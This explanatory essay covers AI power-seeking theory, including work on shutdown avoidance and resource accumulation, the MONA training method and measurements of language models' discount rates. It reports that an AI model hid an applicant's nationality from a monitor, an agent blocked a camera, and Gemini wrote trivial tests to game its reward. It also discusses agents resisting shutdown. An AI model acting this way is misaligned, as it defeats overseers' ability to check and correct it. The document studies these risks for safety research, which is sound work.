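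Training with γ close to 1 might also produce the opposite gap, where an agent has habits that happened to earn reward but does little planning. The LessWrong post *power seeking agents will likely be developed* argues that the first stage of training produces only a simulator, which continues text without pursuing any result in the world. It argues that models will start to pursue results once developers apply reinforcement learning to long tasks.

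The threshold of 0.9981 therefore applies to an agent that really plans with that discount factor. Researchers have to measure a trained model's time preference separately.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what the best behaviour looks like across the many goals an agent might have. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives a reward, and γ can take any value from 0 to 1. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

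POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over goals of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the largest discounted total of rewards the agent can get starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can't affect it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In one example, each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent in a shutdown state can never leave, so its POWER is 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards. In a third case, the agent can stay where it is or visit the second state, but it must come straight back from a visit. When γ is near 0, the agent counts little beyond the next step, and its POWER is close to 2/3. As γ approaches 1, its POWER falls to 7/12, because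 later steps count too and the agent can't stay in the second state even when the reward there is higher.

Turner and colleagues define what holds for "most" goals by taking an assignment of rewards to states and shuffling it in every possible way. A claim holds for most goals if, for every original assignment, at least as many shuffles support it as oppose it.

One of their results holds for every γ. If one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything the agent could do after another action, and the agent can't reach either region in any other way, the first action tends to be optimal. Few environments have such exact symmetry.

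Another result applies more widely, but only when γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. Such agents tend to end up where the most final patterns of behaviour are available. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most goals favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, without its usual scoring. Moving towards a ghost ends the game, whereas survival leaves thousands of possible final patterns open. Turner (2022) later extended the theorems from perfect optimisers to a wide range of decision procedures.

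When only the long-run average counts, nothing that happens in a finite period matters. The agent would work for a million years to reach a slightly better final pattern. It has no end date and no impatience. Such agents often have no best plan, but here one always exists because the number of states is finite.

### From avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, "optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources", to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad objects that they make the step to resource accumulation "without extended argument", even though an agent can avoid shutdown and keep its options open without acquiring anything.

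Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is that an agent might need as many resources as possible to keep its options open, partly to stop people from closing them off. Drawing on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, he replies that disempowering people could also remove options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. And a preference for keeping options is weaker than a drive to make every option as secure as possible. The second is to say that these agents seek power by definition. But power in this sense means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that in order to help humanity or save the whales.

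Thorstad also questions the method of counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent moves around freely and counts sheep, but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it, which would make it an easy way to keep AI systems safe. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but that would mean no longer counting states in the way that made shutdown look unattractive.

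His remaining objection is that an agent acts on its actual goal, so it matters little what most reshuffled versions of that goal would favour. Turner and colleagues partly concede this by noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that this may be hard.

Thorstad is right about the missing step, and the theory of saving shows how an agent can show one of the two behaviours without the other. The agent with γ = 0.99 and daily steps still has a use for its remaining stock, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even as it depletes that stock. An agent that expects a successor to continue its work may grow its resources quickly and still accept shutdown.

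The condition that γ is close to 1 does give the conjecture some support. Imagine an agent that collects options before it learns its goal. At each step it can double the number of options, but it gets no reward until it stops and settles on the best one. If each option is equally likely to yield anything from 0 to 1 per step, the best of n options yields n/(n + 1) on average. Another doubling is worthwhile only while

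n < 1/(2(1 − γ)) − 1.

Starting with one option, the agent stops at 64 options if γ = 0.99, at 512 if γ = 0.999 and at 65,536 if γ = 0.99999. A more patient agent collects far more options, but it always stops if γ is below 1, because each extra option adds less to the payoff, which cannot exceed 1, while each doubling delays the whole payoff.

### Models in which resources produce more resources

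Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model includes reinvestment, because actions can produce resources, and the agent's resources determine which actions it can take next. Resources can include technologies that turn one kind of resource into another. The model can also represent space travel by letting the agent act in a distant region only after it has spent the resources needed to reach it.

A cheap lunch does no harm, and a stronger theorem holds for a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. If the resources a cheap lunch produces there make possible a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve, every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. The same holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, provided that it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

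Their worked example, the "Bit Universe", has no resource growth, because the agent can't reinvest energy to get more of it. Each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, or use one unit to change another bit to the value it prefers. If it has enough bits to change elsewhere, it burns all the bits in a region it doesn't care about, or all but one.

Tarsney counts resources, along with information and better thinking, as ways of increasing an agent's power. His model is a finite decision tree in which goals concern only the final outcomes. Investment can appear as a branch that leads to more options later, but the tree has no rate of return or discount rate unless someone adds them. Spending a unit now and investing it each allow some outcomes that the other rules out. Spending it, for example, could produce more digits of pi this year. On Tarsney's account,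 it may therefore be impossible to tell which choice gives the agent more power without knowing its final goals.

| Model | Do resources produce more resources? | When does value count? |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | No separate stock, only reachable states | At every step, weighted by γ, or as a long-run average |
| Tarsney | Only if someone builds this into the tree | In the final outcome |
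| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Yes, but not in their worked example | In the final state |
| Theory of saving | Yes, at the rate r | At every moment, weighted by ρ |

None of the first three models includes both a return on reinvestment and a penalty for delay, so they can't determine how much of its resources an agent would reinvest.

### How far ahead must an agent look?

Carlsmith expects AI systems with long-term goals to be more likely to scheme for power. He argues that seeking power only makes sense for an AI with an *adequate temporal horizon*, meaning that its concerns reach far enough ahead for its plan to succeed and for it to use the power it gains. An AI that has five minutes to fetch a cup of coffee gains nothing by taking over the world if the takeover would last longer than that. The horizon an AI needs therefore depends on how fast it could take over.

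He considers this a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk, which often assume that an AI will care about the entire future of the universe. Developers have reason to build systems that can, for example, make money over the next year. That task requires aims that reach a year ahead, but not much further.

The horizon an agent needs also depends on how much it stands to gain. The logarithmic agent with γ = 0.99 and daily steps is too impatient to grow if its resources double only once a year. But if it could give up half its stock now to multiply the rest a millionfold later, it would accept a delay of up to about 298 days. If the attempt used up only 1% of its stock, it would wait almost two years. These delays assume the attempt is certain to succeed, and a chance of failure would shorten them. Even so, a discount rate high enough to prevent ordinary growth may not prevent an attempt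 to seize a large amount of resources at once.

### Training AI systems to be short-sighted

These results suggest that making AI systems care only about the near future could limit their power-seeking. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers systems that want only to score well, for example by earning reward for their current actions. It judges them notably safer than systems that scheme to control the world's resources, because separate instances generally don't share a goal and many could be satisfied with little. Redwood Research still expects wildly superhuman systems of this kind to pose an enormous risk.

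Short-sighted systems may be able to do work with distant benefits. Carlsmith thinks they could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as finding bugs, running short experiments and writing papers for people to check. He also imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about immediate reward could suggest one step at a time. If the person can recognise good steps, the AI gets the most reward by suggesting steps that lead towards the billion. This works only if the AI can't seize control of the reward.

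Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, developed a training method along these lines, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the reward for its action plus the discounted rewards that follow. MONA counts only the current action, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0, but adds an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

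MONA reward = immediate reward + approval.

The overseer must judge the action without seeing its actual results. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on results, the problem MONA is meant to prevent could return.

That problem is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent combines several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

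In a second experiment, a model reviewing loan applications learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its notes, where a monitor couldn't detect it, and then used the nationality to make its decision. In a third, an agent in a simple grid world learned to block a camera so that it could score twice. Ordinary training produced both behaviors, and MONA prevented them. The language-model tasks had only two steps each, so they are a limited test for work that lasts months.

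Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, and MONA can't prevent misbehaviour in a single step, such as flattering the user. The method may also make systems less capable, because they won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

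Setting γ = 0 corresponds to an infinite discount rate ρ, whatever the length of a step, so a MONA agent has no reason of its own to reinvest. But it will build data centres if the overseer approves of this. How fast its resources grow then depends on the overseer's patience, so a company that wants to expand as fast as possible could use a completely short-sighted agent to do it.

### Would short horizons be enough?

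Developers may not want short-sighted systems. A core claim of 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* is that people will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. Carlsmith also sees strong pressure to build such systems, since a company might want its AI to make it as profitable as possible over a year. *power seeking agents will likely be developed* adds that it will probably be difficult to stop others from building them.

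Carlsmith accepts that his proposal could fail in other ways. Some tasks may be too hard for people to check even one step at a time. Developers may lack enough control over a system's goals, and systems trained directly on long-term results may do better work. People might also find it easy to turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term planner. To this last worry, he replies that a system people can put to dangerous use does not raise all the same problems as one with dangerous aims of its own.

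An impatient agent may also build a patient one. An agent that cares only about the next five minutes has no reason to prefer a program that shuts down after five minutes to one that serves it equally well for that time and then pursues its own plans for centuries. Steady discounting protects against this slightly better than a sharp cut-off does. An agent with γ = 0.99 wants its resources spent quickly, so it would not willingly hand them to a successor that saved most of them. But it would still care very little about what its successor did after the first few hundred steps.

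Tětek and colleagues analyse agents that can rewrite themselves. An agent that always takes the best action by its own standards, but has a slightly wrong discount factor, can lose no more value than it could without this ability. Small errors in choosing actions are more dangerous. If the agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to ε, its loss after t steps can reach

the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ).

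The second figure is the most the agent could gain from then on if it can earn at most one unit of reward per step. The loss can grow because discounting makes distant harms look small, so an error of size ε may be enough for the agent to accept a change that does great damage later. With ε = 0.1, it could lose everything after about 45 steps if γ = 0.9, 690 steps if γ = 0.99 and 9,200 steps if γ = 0.999. These are worst cases for an agent that can change itself without limit and that no human can correct, but they suggest that strong discounting makes self-modification riskier.

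With daily steps and γ = 0.99, an agent would not invest in factories that double every year, but it would invest in anything that doubles in less than 69 days, as copies of software on rented or stolen computers might. A designer can prevent this by lowering γ or shortening the step, but this makes the agent less useful. For example, with hourly steps and γ = 0.99, the agent grows only if its resources double within 2.9 days, but it also gives a result two weeks away only about 3% of the weight of an immediate one.

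Short horizons also do little to protect resources that are ready to use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about a hundred million joules in plants and other living matter. An agent with a horizon of one day has no reason to build solar panels that take more than a day to produce as much energy as was used to make them. But it could burn what already grows there and get ten days' worth of sunlight energy at once.

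A small amount of patience can also undo the effect of strong discounting. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares the risks from several kinds of system that want to score well, and indicates how sensitive each outcome is to a slight long-term desire for power. The theory of saving shows why such a desire could matter. Suppose 98% of the initial weight in an agent's discount function decays with γ = 0.99 per day, and the other 2% decays at only 1% a year. The patient 2% raises the area under the function from 0.27 to about 2.27 years, so a logarithmic agent that can't commit its later self to a plan spends at a rate of 44% of its stock a year instead of 367%. If the stock would double every year without spending, it now doubles in less than three years, whereas without the patient 2% it would halve every twelve weeks.

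## Time preference measured in language models

Researchers have begun to measure directly how patient trained language models are, because the discount factor that developers use in training does not determine this. They mostly use a method from psychology and economics in which they offer the model a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later, and vary the amounts until its choice changes.

### From choices to a discount rate

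Suppose a model chooses $100 now over $109 in a year, but would wait a year for $111. It is then roughly indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a year. The implied discount rate is the natural logarithm of 110/100, or about 9.5% a year under continuous compounding. Over short delays, small differences in the amounts change the implied rate a lot. Indifference between $100 now and $101 in a month implies a rate of about 12% a year.

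The measured rate is a discount rate on money, which, as Ramsey explained, may say nothing about impatience. A model's choices may imply 5% only because it has learned what interest rates usually are. Using the measured figure as the utility discount rate ρ in the Ramsey rule would therefore be a mistake.

### Implied interest rates in sixteen models

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The study asked every question 20 times, swapped the order of the options half the time, and found the single interest rate that best matched each model's choices. It also gave each model a reliability score, which is 1 if every choice fits that rate and would be about 0.5 if the model answered at random.

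Fourteen of the sixteen models had overall rates between 3.8% and 7.5% a year. The other two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, were just over 11%. Reliability ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 and tended to be higher in newer models. The table lists six of the models.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 0.94 |
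| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus discount at a nearly constant rate. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate falls with delay, as it does in people who discount hyperbolically, but Fish and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. The model may add a fixed charge for any wait, however short. If it discounted at 9% and added a fixed $1.30, its implied rates would be about 24% at one month, 11.5% at six months, 10% at one year and 9% at five years, fairly close to the measured rates.

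In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 a month later. It wrote that the payer might default, that the user might forget to claim the money or need it in an emergency, and that $5 was too little for the trouble. Most of these are reasons to expect less from the later payment, like the soldier's doubt that he will live to spend his pay, rather than impatience in the sense of ρ.

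In a separate test, Fish and colleagues told the models which interest rate the user wanted, from 1% to 20%, and offered sums close to the point of indifference. The fifteen models in this test chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. So a company that wants its AI agent to discount at 15% can probably tell it to, at least for simple choices, and the model's default rate then matters much less.

### How much the result depends on the test

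Small changes in wording had almost no effect on the implied discount rates. Fish and colleagues tested six models, giving the user one of 36 names. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the rates, and the name had no significant effect.

A different questionnaire gives a very different answer. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard set of 27 questions that psychologists use on people. The scoring assumes hyperbolic discounting, in which a sum A received after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) now, so a higher k means less patience. They report a k of about 0.013 for a human control group, 0.0025 for the small open model Qwen3-4B, and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B and for versions of Claude and Gemini. On this measure, the models are five to eight times as patient as people.

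The models seem less patient when these figures are converted to yearly rates. With k = 0.0016, $100 in six months is worth about $77 now, which implies a discount rate of 51% a year. At the same delay, the Claude and Gemini models in *EconEvals* had rates between about 4% and 12%. The two studies may have used different model versions, and the questionnaire is coarse, which is probably why three different models got exactly the same k. Even so, the gap is large enough that a claim like "Claude discounts at 5%" is at best true of one kind of question.

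Some tests use sums and delays that can't detect a low discount rate. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models by asking where in a list of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, they would first switch to the later payment. The highest discount factor on the paper's scale is 0.95 (19 divided by 20), so a model that waits four weeks for the extra cent could have any discount rate below 67% a year.

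Some of these models gave no usable answer. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o varied so widely that Mazyaki and colleagues compare the models to random number generators. GPT-4o did much better in *EconEvals*, with a reliability of 0.87. *EconEvals* asked for one choice at a time and told the model to reason about it, while Mazyaki and colleagues asked only for the number of a question. The format may therefore explain at least part of the incoherence.

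In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters choices between earlier and later sums of $6 to $85, with delays of up to 180 days. They estimated how the chance of choosing the later sum depended on the delay and on the extra money. For most models, the fitted pattern did not match ordinary discounting. Qwen3-4B even required less extra money for a longer wait. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required more, though its answers changed when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

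Nobody can assign most of these models a discount rate on this evidence, but it doesn't show that small models have strange preferences about time. Anyone who discounts at 5% a year would wait in nearly every one of these questions, because the later sum is usually at least a few per cent larger and never more than six months away. The remaining variation in their answers would be mostly noise, and a curve fitted to noise can slope either way.

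### Whose patience the choices measure

In *EconEvals* the model chooses for a user, so its answer reflects that person's apparent interests or what a sensible financial adviser would recommend. This is useful for assessing an assistant that will handle other people's money, but it is weak evidence about an AI system with its own goals, which would value resources for what they contribute to those goals.

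Asking the model what it prefers for itself doesn't fix this, because it has no use for the money. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between $20 and $30 and printed its reasoning. The model wrote that it has no preferences and can't receive money, considered answering "indifferent", speculated about what the user was testing, and finally picked $30. If it has no clear reason to prefer the larger of two sums, its choice between two dates can hardly reveal much about its patience.

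Models may also reproduce findings about people from their training data, and their answers seem to match the direction of some human results. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that the discount rate k rose from 0.0025 to 0.0041 for Qwen3-4B when it answered as a heroin user, and from 0.0016 to 0.0025 for Qwen3-8B. Heroin users do discount more steeply than other people on this questionnaire, but even in this role both models discounted far less steeply than the human control group. In the tests by Mazyaki and colleagues, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini preferred earlier payments when the prompt described a national disaster, and later ones when it cast them as a finance minister.

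These were also the only two of the twelve models that responded strongly to a plain instruction to be future-oriented or present-oriented. GPT-4o's choices shifted in the opposite direction from the instruction. The two models made patient choices when the prompt told them to act as an AI agent, and Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that the models regard themselves as future-oriented. But the models may just have been playing another role, since people often write about AI systems as calculating and free of human impulses.

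The models can't only be imitating ordinary people, because they are much more patient than people when they aren't given a role to play. A model that had learned the expected answer from finance textbooks would give a discount rate near 5%, as most models in *EconEvals* did. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the rates they measured apply in other settings.

### Deadlines and internal activations

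The theory's predictions for finite horizons can apply only to a model that responds to an end date. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested for this with 960 investment prompts, each offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. The decisive prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward. Without a deadline, however, its preference was stable when the order changed, so a consistent time preference does not imply that a model can plan around a date.

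Of the 30 models compared, only leading commercial ones, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, respected the deadline at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, encode a prompt's time horizon, and that the model turns this into a preference for one option just before it starts to answer. They then identified a direction that separates long-term from short-term answers, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was running. In the most effective setting, this raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4-fold, which would increase a 50% chance to 77%.

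The same intervention changed the model's free writing. The model wrote about strategy when pushed one way and about dealing with the most urgent problems first when pushed the other way. A stronger push made the text worse. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and all of it comes from one small model. The intervention changed which answers the model favoured, but it may have done so by making the model talk more about the long term. Testing whether it also changes how the model plans would require a task with many steps.

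### Saving and running a business

None of these choices lets a model's savings grow from one decision to the next, though economics exercises do let hypothetical savings grow. *STEER-ME* (2025) includes problems in which a consumer spreads spending over several periods, and the right answer follows the year-by-year version of the Ramsey rule. Solving them shows that a model knows the theory, but it might save quite differently with resources of its own.

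*AI Financial Advice* (2026) compares a language model's saving advice with a standard model of how people should save over a lifetime. The advice relied on rules of thumb: 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and recommended spending followed income closely instead of staying smooth. The advice was also to run down savings more slowly in retirement than the standard model recommends. If the language model managed its own resources this way, it would still hold a large stock when its horizon ended. But the advice may have included an adjustment for people who tend to save less than they plan, since they may need a higher target.

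Fish and colleagues also had models do simulated business tasks for 100 periods, but money earned in one period could not be spent in the next. One of their checks is still relevant to end dates. In a purchasing task, the model had to find the best plan by trial and error, so trying a new plan was a small investment in information for later attempts. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was told that it had 100 attempts, it tried fewer new plans at two levels of difficulty and more at the third. Knowing the end date therefore had no consistent effect, though the check covered only one old model.

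Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) comes closer to the question. In this simulation, a model operates a vending machine and is scored on its profit. But as Fish and colleagues point out, nobody can calculate the best possible actions in it, so there is no benchmark for how much a model should reinvest. The score also can't measure patience, because if only accumulated profit counts, patient and impatient agents should both reinvest whenever it pays off before the end, as in the earlier case of a goal that depends on the stock at a fixed date. A model that stopped buying supplies near the end would show that it understood the deadline, but not how patient it was.

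### An experiment that would measure reinvestment

To measure patience, a simulation has to make the model give something up when it reinvests. Suppose a model starts with 100 units. In each round it uses some of them on its goal and reinvests the rest, which earn a return before the next round. Its score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the amounts it uses. The experimenter varies the return, the number of rounds and the chance that the game ends early.

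Let q be the chance that the game continues after each round, and n the number of rounds left if nothing ends it early. The rule of one over the area under the discount function applies here too, except that the area becomes a sum. A player that cares only about its score should use this share of its stock:

1/(1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1)).

The predicted share is 1/n when the game has a certain end and 1 − q when it has no fixed end.

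| When the game ends | Share used in the first round | Stock at a 10% return | Stock at a 100% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 rounds | 5% | grows for 9 rounds | grows for 18 rounds |
| After 5 rounds | 20% | shrinks from the start | grows for 3 rounds |
| 5% chance after each round | 5% | grows 4.5% a round | grows 90% a round |
| 20% chance after each round | 20% | shrinks 12% a round | grows 60% a round |

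The first and third versions both last 20 rounds on average and have the same best first move. After that, the share should rise to 100% by the final round if the end is certain, but stay at 5% if it is random. A model that saved by rule of thumb would probably treat the two versions alike.

Raising the return should leave the share used unchanged, because the score is logarithmic. If each round's score were −1/c (θ = 2), where c is the amount used, the best share with a 5% chance of ending would rise from about 7% at the lower return to 31% at the higher one. The experimenter could therefore check whether a model responds to the curvature of its goal.

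If the model is told how the game is scored, the game mainly tests competence, as do the stated interest rates in *EconEvals*. To measure a model's default patience, the experimenter would have to leave open how much each round counts and use a resource that the model needs for its task. For example, the model might have to translate documents with a budget of computing time, which it could also rent out to pay for more computing time. If it used 8% of its budget on translation each round when 5% was best for a patient agent with logarithmic returns, it would be acting as if it had an extra discount factor of about 0.97 per round. The experimenter would need to repeat the test with different wording, amounts and tasks, and disguise the textbook problem, which models may recognise.

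Another version of the game would let the model spend units to make shutdown less likely. At a 10% return, a player with the logarithmic score should be willing to spend up to 84 of its 100 units to lower the chance of the game ending from 20% to 5% per round. If a model spent more than that, or spent anything when later rounds didn't count towards its score, its stated goal could not explain the spending.
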